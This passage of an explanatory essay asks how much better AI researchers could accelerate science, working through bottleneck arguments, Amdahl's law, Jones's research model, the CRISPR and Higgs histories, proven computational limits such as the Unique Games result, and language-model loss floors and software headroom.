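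Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), argue that the bottleneck lies in scientific institutions. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but on the measures they review, progress stayed constant or slowed. About 90 percent of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with 50 percent in 2015. They compare speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a toll booth.

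On this argument, science is held back mainly by scientists' limited attention. Nobody can read everything, so as papers multiply, researchers keep citing the famous ones and overlook new ideas. Universities make this worse by rewarding people for the number of papers they write, which discourages risky projects. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study that fits this account. Scientists who used AI wrote more papers and rose faster in their careers, but AI-assisted research concentrated on a smaller set of questions. The study can't show that AI caused these differences.

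This version of the argument weakens the case for better researchers the least, because it concerns the number of papers, and a better researcher might write the same number of better ones. A reader also objected that the essay describes the AI tools of 2025, while the forecasts it criticises are about far more capable systems. Attention is also a smaller obstacle inside an AI company, which can adopt a cheaper training method as soon as its own tests confirm the saving, without persuading a whole profession.

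Dario Amodei accepts much of the argument and still rejects its conclusion. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- **Speed of the outside world:** cells, animals and machinery take a certain time to respond, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data:** particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
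- **Intrinsic complexity:** nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Constraints from humans:** laws, habits and ethics rule out some methods and delay others.
- **Physical laws:** nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei nevertheless expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thinks most of the five limits are firm at first, but that researchers can use intelligence to get around them, by inventing a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment or by improving the system of clinical trials. He is less hopeful about fitting a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others.

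Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, advise discounting forecasts from the heads of AI companies, who benefit from optimism when they raise money. Amodei's tenfold speed-up also comes from a "country of geniuses", with millions of copies of an AI working 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so it reflects number and speed as well as quality. Some people also want to keep certain limits. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems themselves.

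### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a formula for the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If thinking takes a share p of a project's time and becomes s times as fast, then by Amdahl's law

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
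| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If a ten-month project consists of three months of thinking and seven months of waiting, even instant thought would only shorten it to seven months. Thinking ten times as fast would achieve 90% of that gain, so thinking a million times as fast would add little more.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. Agrawal and colleagues cite the economist Charles Jones, who calculated that automating all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of US output, would raise output by only 50 percent.

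Amdahl's law also implies that biology can advance ten times as fast, as Amodei forecasts, only if unavoidable waiting makes up at most a tenth of the time that progress takes now. Amodei believes this is possible because most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so laboratories could pursue many at once. If unavoidable waiting instead made up half of the time, progress could at most double in speed.

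### Jones's model

Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) expresses this as a number that varies by field in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*.

In Jones's model, research consists of many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. "Machines" includes AI, microscopes, telescopes and everything else a laboratory uses except staff. The pace of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and a parameter θ. This parameter sets how much the slowest tasks limit overall progress, as ρ does in the formula for labour and compute. At θ = −1, the model combines tasks as Amdahl's law does. Jones treats −1 as typical because he and a colleague estimated a median of about −1 across several hundred fields, though they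 measured differences between people, not machines.

The marginal return to better machines then equals their share of the research budget. In the United States, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, so making all of those things 1 percent better speeds up progress by about a third of 1 percent. As machines improve, their share of the budget shrinks, and so does the return.

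| Improvement in machines | Pace of progress | Gain from the next 1 percent of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.33% |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 0.14% |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 0.05% |
| Unlimited | 2.25 | none |

Amdahl's law alone would give a maximum speedup of 1.5. But if machines were perfect, the laboratory could also take the third of its budget that it spends on them and hire 50% more people for the remaining tasks, which would raise the maximum to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because it can't replace equipment such as telescopes, the maximum falls to 1.44.

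The outlook improves greatly once AI takes over tasks that people do now. If h is the share of those tasks that people keep, and machines are perfect at everything else,

maximum pace = 1 ÷ (⅔ × h)²

If AI takes over a quarter of people's tasks, the maximum pace is 4 times the present one. The maximum rises to 9 times if AI takes over half the tasks and 225 times if it takes over 90 percent. AI has to take over slightly more than half the tasks for a tenfold acceleration, however intelligent it is. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than brilliance at a few of them.

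He supports this with cases in which machines became far better than people at one task. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at the same pace. A more recent case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, quotes its co-creator Demis Hassabis as comparing the achievement to a billion years of doctoral students' time. Jones points out that AlphaFold has not, by itself, sped up drug design very much.

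These cases show that a superhuman tool for one step of research is far less useful than its speed suggests. They are weaker evidence about a superhuman researcher, who would also choose which proteins to study and which results to follow up.

The exact limits also depend heavily on the formula. Agrawal and colleagues split research into four stages: asking a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the stages, as Shockley multiplied a scientist's abilities, so a tenfold gain at any stage raises the total tenfold, with no maximum. Both models describe bottlenecks, but only one of them puts a ceiling on what very great intelligence can add.

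### How better thought can shorten the wait

Amdahl's law and Jones's model both hold the rest of the work fixed while thought improves. That assumption suits a researcher who only thinks faster, but a better researcher would choose different experiments and might need fewer. In the project with seven months of waiting, reducing thinking time to zero makes the project 1.4 times as fast. If the researcher also needs only half the experiments, it is 2.9 times as fast, and with a tenth of the experiments it is 14 times as fast.

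Clinical trials are a good test, because they look like the hardest delay to shorten. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. By the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about

patients per group = 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's benefit in standard deviations. A drug with a benefit of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, and one with a benefit of 0.8 needs only 25. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well. A researcher who found better drugs would therefore also get through trials sooner. But good drugs don't make side effects easier to find. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people, however effective the drug is. If the harm takes five years to appear, the trial takes five years.

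Even when drug trials can't be shortened, choosing better drugs to test can make more of them succeed. Suppose a drug takes three years to choose and seven to test, and one in ten succeeds. A researcher who chose instantly would save three years on each drug. One who chose so well that five in ten succeeded would still wait seven years for each trial, but would get five times as many working drugs from the same number of trials and patients. Kelly's argument is about the delay before the first result, but over several decades the number of successes matters more.

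A better researcher might also supply some of the scarce inputs. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as better microscopes and cheap genome sequencing, and they give other biologists more data. Amodei thinks intelligence limits how often such discoveries occur, because the same few people make them repeatedly, often in small projects that nobody expected much from. This pattern is some evidence for his view, but it could also come from cumulative advantage, in which early success brings resources that make later success more likely.

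Some of the missing data exists only in people's habits. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chip-making machines. He argues that no one at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because each of many employees knows a few small tricks. An AI system could learn such tricks only if a factory agreed to record its staff at work and then let the system suggest changes and try them out. Smith expects large gains from this, but says they would come from handling huge amounts of data quickly rather than from greater intelligence.

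### CRISPR and the Higgs boson

If thought is sometimes the scarce input, there should be discoveries that people could have made long before they did. Amodei's main example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He writes that biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it this way.

The history is less favourable to him than that summary. In 1987, Japanese researchers reported strange repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA, and nobody knew they had anything to do with immunity. The clue was that the stretches between the repeats match the DNA of viruses that attack bacteria. Researchers could notice a match only if they had the virus's sequence, and few were available at first. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica found matches in 2003 and inferred that bacteria were keeping a record of past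 infections. Several journals rejected his paper, which appeared in 2005. An experiment confirmed the idea in 2007, and in 2012 researchers showed they could direct the system to cut almost any DNA sequence.

Researchers therefore spent much of the 25 years waiting for data, and more than one year waiting for a journal. A better researcher could perhaps have saved several years after 2005, when the immune system's purpose was public but nobody had yet published its use as a tool. Such a researcher might also have suspected viruses in the 1990s and produced the missing data by sequencing some on purpose, but nobody can say how likely that was.

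Narayanan and Kapoor unintentionally give a purer example of science held back by the lack of a better idea. Astronomers could predict the planets' positions about equally well with the Earth or the Sun at the centre, so more accurate prediction could not decide between the two models. The Sun-centred model won because it gave a much simpler explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to warn that AI may improve predictions from wrong theories and so prolong their use. But the observations had been available for centuries, so a better theorist would have helped in a way that a system that only fits curves would not.

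The discovery of the Higgs boson, by contrast, did depend on a new instrument. Peter Higgs and other physicists published the theory behind the particle in 1964, but the theory didn't predict its mass. The LEP collider near Geneva searched for it until 2000. LEP's best chance was to produce a Higgs boson together with another particle, the Z boson. Physicists now know that the two have masses of about 125 and 91 billion electronvolts, so producing both took a collision energy of about 216 billion. LEP reached only 209 billion, so even a brilliant analysis of its data couldn't have found the pair. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider.

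Better minds could still have shortened that wait a little. Shortly after the new collider started up in 2008, a faulty electrical connection shut it down for more than a year, and a better engineer might have caught the fault. Better minds would have had more trouble securing money and permission. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a more powerful collider, already under construction in Texas, after its expected cost rose by billions of dollars.

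### Mathematics, machine learning and drug development

Jones expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software, where thought is nearly all of the work, and only modestly in drug development and particle physics. Fields differ in what they need from outside the researcher's head:

| | Pure mathematics | Machine learning | Drug development |
|---|---|---|---|
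| Source of evidence | Proofs | Training runs | Cells, animals and patients |
| Wait for a result | Time to check the proof | Minutes to months | Days to years |
| Scarcest input besides thought | Computing power, for AI systems | Experiment compute | Patients, time and approval |

His formula can give rough figures for these fields. Let s be thought's share of research spending, and suppose that thought becomes perfect and costs nothing. Suppose too that the better researcher gets k times as much from every experiment. At θ = −1,

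maximum pace = k ÷ (1 − s)²

Ho and Whitfill guess that two-thirds of AI research spending goes to compute, which would leave a third for thought. The shares for the other two fields are invented.

| Field | Thought's share of spending | Maximum if only thinking improves | Maximum if each experiment also yields five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 95% | 400 times | hardly applies |
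| Machine learning | 33% | 2.25 times | 11 times |
| Drug development | 10% | 1.2 times | 6 times |

The argument from bottlenecks fails most clearly in mathematics, where the proofs AI systems produced in 2026 are what one would expect if thought were the scarce input. The figure of 400 depends on the share assumed, and a share of 90 percent would have given 100, so it isn't a forecast.

In the other two fields, the gains depend almost entirely on k. If a better researcher runs the same experiments and only thinks about them faster, the gains are small, as the critics say. If the researcher chooses experiments that are worth five times as much, even drug development could go several times as fast. But the formula counts money, not calendar time, so it overstates the gains in a field where each test takes years and the next test depends on the result.

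Machine learning has two advantages over drug development that its share of spending doesn't reflect. Its experiments run on computers the company already controls, need no patients or regulatory approval, and can take minutes when they are small. Its discoveries can also make later experiments cheaper, whereas a successful cancer drug doesn't halve the cost of testing the next one. A fixed supply of chips may still limit the pace of progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* puts that limit at around 30 times today's pace for one of its settings, which is much higher than most laboratory sciences could expect from better thinking alone.

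## Problems that have no better solution to find

If the best known solution to a problem is already the best possible, a better researcher can't improve on it, even with unlimited chips, time and money. For some problems, a careful child can find the best possible solution.

### Exact limits

Noughts and crosses has only 765 positions, counting rotations and reflections as the same, so anyone with enough patience can work out the right move in each. Two players who have done so always draw, and a vastly more intelligent player would also draw against either of them. It could do better only against weaker players, by luring them into mistakes.

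Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues finished a computation they had begun in 1989 and proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The best human already played close to perfectly. In 1992 the champion Marion Tinsley played 39 games against Schaeffer's program Chinook, winning four, losing two and drawing 33. Even a perfect player would draw most games against someone who errs so rarely.

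Sorting a list has a limit that anyone can calculate. Like k yes-or-no experiments, k comparisons of two items can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities. A list of n different items can be in n! orders, so

minimum comparisons ≥ log₂(n!)

Five items have 120 possible orders. Six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders and seven at most 128, so no method can always sort the items with fewer than seven comparisons. The next table applies the formula to a million items.

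| Method | Comparisons needed, at most |
|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 500 billion |
| Merge sort, which John von Neumann invented in 1945 | 18.95 million |
| Theoretical minimum | 18.49 million |

To sort a million items, merge sort needs about 26,000 times fewer comparisons in the worst case than checking every pair. No researcher, however able, could reduce merge sort's worst-case number of comparisons by more than another 2.4 percent.

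Engineers have come even closer to a limit on communication. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel can carry at most

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second without errors, where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A channel one megahertz wide with a ratio of 15, for example, can carry four million bits per second. Shannon's proof did not supply a practical code that reaches the limit. A code that space probes used in the 1970s needed nearly three times the minimum power. Turbo codes, which Claude Berrou and colleagues presented in 1993, needed about 17 percent more than the minimum, and in 2001 another group simulated a code that needed less than 1 percent more. A brilliant coding theorist could now save almost no power on such a channel, but might still find codes that are quicker to decode.

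### What the Unique Games proof rules out

For many practical problems, nobody can calculate the best solution in a reasonable time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe NP-hard problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it.

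Programmers therefore settle for approximations. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that guarantees about 87.86 percent of the maximum number of links. Nobody improved on that guarantee in the next thirty years, but proofs had ruled out only guarantees above about 94 percent, so a better researcher might have found a method with a guarantee between those two figures.

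The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implied that there was no better solution to find. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. In a unique game, each point of a network gets one of a fixed set of colours, and each link specifies, for every colour at one end, the colour required at the other. If some colouring satisfies every link, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one point and following the links. The difficulty starts when even the best colouring breaks a few links.

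OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) states the theorem for any two small fractions ε and δ. With enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network in which some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the links from one in which no colouring satisfies more than δ. If both fractions are 0.01, no fast method can tell networks where 99 percent of the links can be satisfied from those where at most 1 percent can, unless every NP-hard problem has a fast method. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, the theorem makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard technique called semidefinite programming on a range of optimisation problems.

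OpenAI also proved some of these consequences directly. If the best division of a network cuts 1,000 links, Goemans and Williamson's method guarantees 878 on average, and guaranteeing 879 is NP-hard. In the Vertex Cover problem, the aim is to choose as few points as possible so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. A beginner can take any link that has no chosen end, choose both its ends, and repeat until no such links remain. The best solution must include at least one end of each link the beginner took, so the beginner never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary. Guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard, so on this measure the best human and a superintelligent researcher do no better than the beginner.

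The proof still leaves a better researcher plenty to do. The limit applies to a guarantee that must hold for every possible network, but a delivery company needs good answers only for its own roads. Methods often do far better on real problems than their guarantees. For example, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a neural network of just three neurons is NP-hard in the worst case. Companies now train models with many billions of parameters, because they don't need the best possible network and their data are not the worst case.

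A slower method could also give a better guarantee, and it might not be as slow as people had assumed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed to solve certain NP-hard problems must grow exponentially with their size. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved it in late October. The disproof doesn't provide a fast method for NP-hard problems, so the Unique Games limits still apply.

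### Assumed limits

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of several limits that researchers relied on without proof. Another concerned the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists widely assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2. Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, showed that this was wrong by finding a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The improvement so far is tiny: for a million numbers, about 1 percent fewer steps, before allowing for the new method's overheads.

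Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work of training an AI model. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. Many researchers hoped to reduce the exponent almost to 2, which would make multiplying two matrices hardly slower than writing them down. In October OpenAI found a method with an exponent of 9/4, which Shpilka (2026) explains in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes a follow-up from November 24, a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that an independent rebuild of the computer-checked part passed two checking programs.

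| Exponent | Steps for matrices of 10,000 × 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 (ordinary method) | 1 trillion |
| 2.37 (best before October 2026) | 3 billion |
| 9/4 (best possible) | 1 billion |
| 2 (the old hope, now ruled out) | 100 million |

These counts omit constant factors, which made the earlier record-breaking methods useless for matrices of practical size. Even so, someone who used the conjecture in September to estimate how much improvement was still possible would have said thirtyfold, when the true figure was threefold.

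People can be wrong in either direction about how much room for improvement remains, and a strong researcher's failure to find an improvement doesn't prove that none exists. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372. Some of the others may require something impossible, while others may have been too hard for that model.

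### The floor in language modelling

Machine learning has its own estimated limit, called the irreducible loss. Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate a language model's loss in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty, which no mind could do, because a writer can often continue a sentence in several ways.

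Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 study changed how developers divide compute between model size and text, fitted this formula to their results:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training text grow, leaving the irreducible 1.69. Each row of the next table is for a million times as much training compute as the row above.

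| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1.4 billion | 3.69 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 70 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion | 1.72 | 0.03 |

The middle row matches Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann's team trained in 2022. Language models have become far more capable since then, even though 87 percent of Chinchilla's loss was already irreducible by this formula.

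A small fall in loss can come with a large gain in ability, because most tokens are easy and a few depend on difficult reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 percent to 90 percent. The average loss falls by only ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045.

The floor is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated from models of finite size. Epoch AI refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the same study and got 1.82 instead of 1.69, which cuts Chinchilla's distance from the floor by about a third. Both figures describe one family of models and one kind of text, and a different design might capture patterns that these models cannot. The irreducible loss is therefore a limit on how well these models can predict this kind of text, and it sets no clear limit on what they could discover.

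### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses, which he calls log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured before the later stages of training. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so the figures are not comparable with Hoffmann's. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main losses. The last column converts each loss into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token.

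| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI were close to a loss floor like the one in Hoffmann's formula, and its compute grew at a steady rate, the decline should have slowed.

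The faster fall can't last long. At 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.70 would reach zero in four and a half years, but no model can predict code perfectly, so the fall must slow before then. If the lowest achievable loss were 0.50 (an invented figure), the loss would reach it in just over a year at the same pace.

It is also unclear how much of the acceleration came from better research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. The steep section could therefore reflect two years of ordinary human research and several delayed increases in compute, all arriving within months. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test uses little text and that OpenAI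 changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models. Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it.

Anthropic responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows that the loss of its models has also fallen over time. Neither company's record shows a floor, though one could lie just beyond the latest model.

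### How much better software could get

Forecasters need a figure for how much software running on the same chips could ever improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that GATE, Epoch AI's model of economic automation, caps improvement over today's software at 10,000 times, while Davidson's 2023 model caps it at a trillion times. Both caps are default settings, not measurements, and Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's far too low.

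The brain offers a rough check on how much software could improve. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the brain, or about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years. A training run of 10²⁷ operations uses a thousand times as much. If the brain is a fair comparison, software could improve at least a thousandfold for a run of that size. But evolution prepared the brain for learning, and a large language model knows many more facts than any person, so the comparison could be far off in either direction.

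Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that there is at least a thousandfold headroom in research taste, largely because they see no flattening among the best humans. Their guess is about how fast a researcher improves the software, while the other two figures are about how good the software can become.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that software progress triples the value of the same chips every year. To see how a limit on software affects the value of a better researcher, suppose this pace continues until software reaches the limit.

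| Greatest possible improvement | At today's pace | 25 times as fast | 250 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 8.4 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 1 trillion times | 25 years | 12 months | 37 days |

With the lower limit, researchers who are ten times better finish about three and a half months sooner, and then nobody can improve efficiency further. With the higher limit, they finish about eleven months sooner. A progress multiplier of 250 therefore helps much less than it might seem to if there is little left to find. The last improvements would probably be the hardest, so the work would take longer than the table shows. Today's pace may also be slower than a tripling. At the rate that Patel and Han measured in small models, a 10,000-fold improvement would take about 15 years.

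Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the multiplier must stop rising at some point. It reaches a million by 2035 in their scenario, but they put little effort into that number and think the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000. They compare estimating the limit to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore. They also suggest reading the million as an average, because AI systems may make some discoveries that humans never would, and for those the multiplier is infinite. But such an average could not be used to estimate how much faster AI systems solve problems that people can also solve.

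### Walsh's diminishing returns and Allen's complexity brake

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues that AI research could slow down without reaching a last improvement. Walsh observes that most AI systems have improved quickly at first and then with great difficulty. If each generation's gain is half the previous one, as in Chalmers's example, a system can improve forever without passing a fixed level.

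The conclusion depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no limit even though each gain is smaller than the last. A system that starts at 1 passes 2 after three generations but needs more than 12,000 to reach 10. Diminishing returns therefore don't imply a ceiling, but they can make progress so slow that the lack of one hardly matters. OpenAI's record doesn't show Walsh's pattern of shrinking gains in 2026, but it covers only a few models since the acceleration began.

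Walsh's argument about computational complexity is stronger. He wrote that a superhuman intelligence still couldn't solve some classes of problems well, "even approximately", and the Unique Games proof now supports him, provided that NP-hard problems have no fast method. He sees no reason to think humans are close to any general limit on intelligence, and little reason to think such a limit must be far above them.

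He also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, who in 2011 expected a "complexity brake" to slow the effort to understand cognition. They argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. This differs from the shortage of easy ideas because the subject itself becomes harder to understand as research advances.

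AI developers have largely avoided the brake by not waiting to understand cognition. Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, which is simple to set up but hard to interpret. The need for specialised knowledge is also less of an obstacle to a system trained on the literature of every speciality. The brake could still matter if further progress required understanding how the models work. For safety, Pachocki also proposes that companies should not go below agreed levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If companies did this, slow progress in understanding models would delay other AI progress.

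### Changing the problem

The limits on sorting and communication can sometimes be avoided without contradicting their proofs. The sorting limit applies only to methods that compare items. Someone with a million exam scores between 0 and 100 can count how many people got each score and write out the sorted list without comparing any two. Shannon's formula likewise applies to a single channel, and engineers have sent more data than it allows for one channel by putting several antennas at each end, which can create several channels in the same band of frequencies.

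OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between the two on OpenAI's chart. Anyone who had measured progress by loss alone would have thought the field was close to its limit. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years to later stages of training and to models that reason before they answer. Kaplan also stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Raschka describes the stages as complementary, with the first giving a model knowledge, later training letting it use that knowledge, and the software around the model letting it apply the knowledge to a task.

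Choosing a better problem is part of research taste, so a better researcher may still be worth having where the original problem leaves no room for improvement. Two people who both know merge sort are equally good at sorting by comparison, but only the one who notices that the list consists of exam scores can sort it without comparisons, by counting how often each score occurs. A new problem helps only if solving it serves the same purpose, and it has limits too. Counting works for exam scores because there are only 101 possible values, but it is no use for a list in which nearly every value is different.
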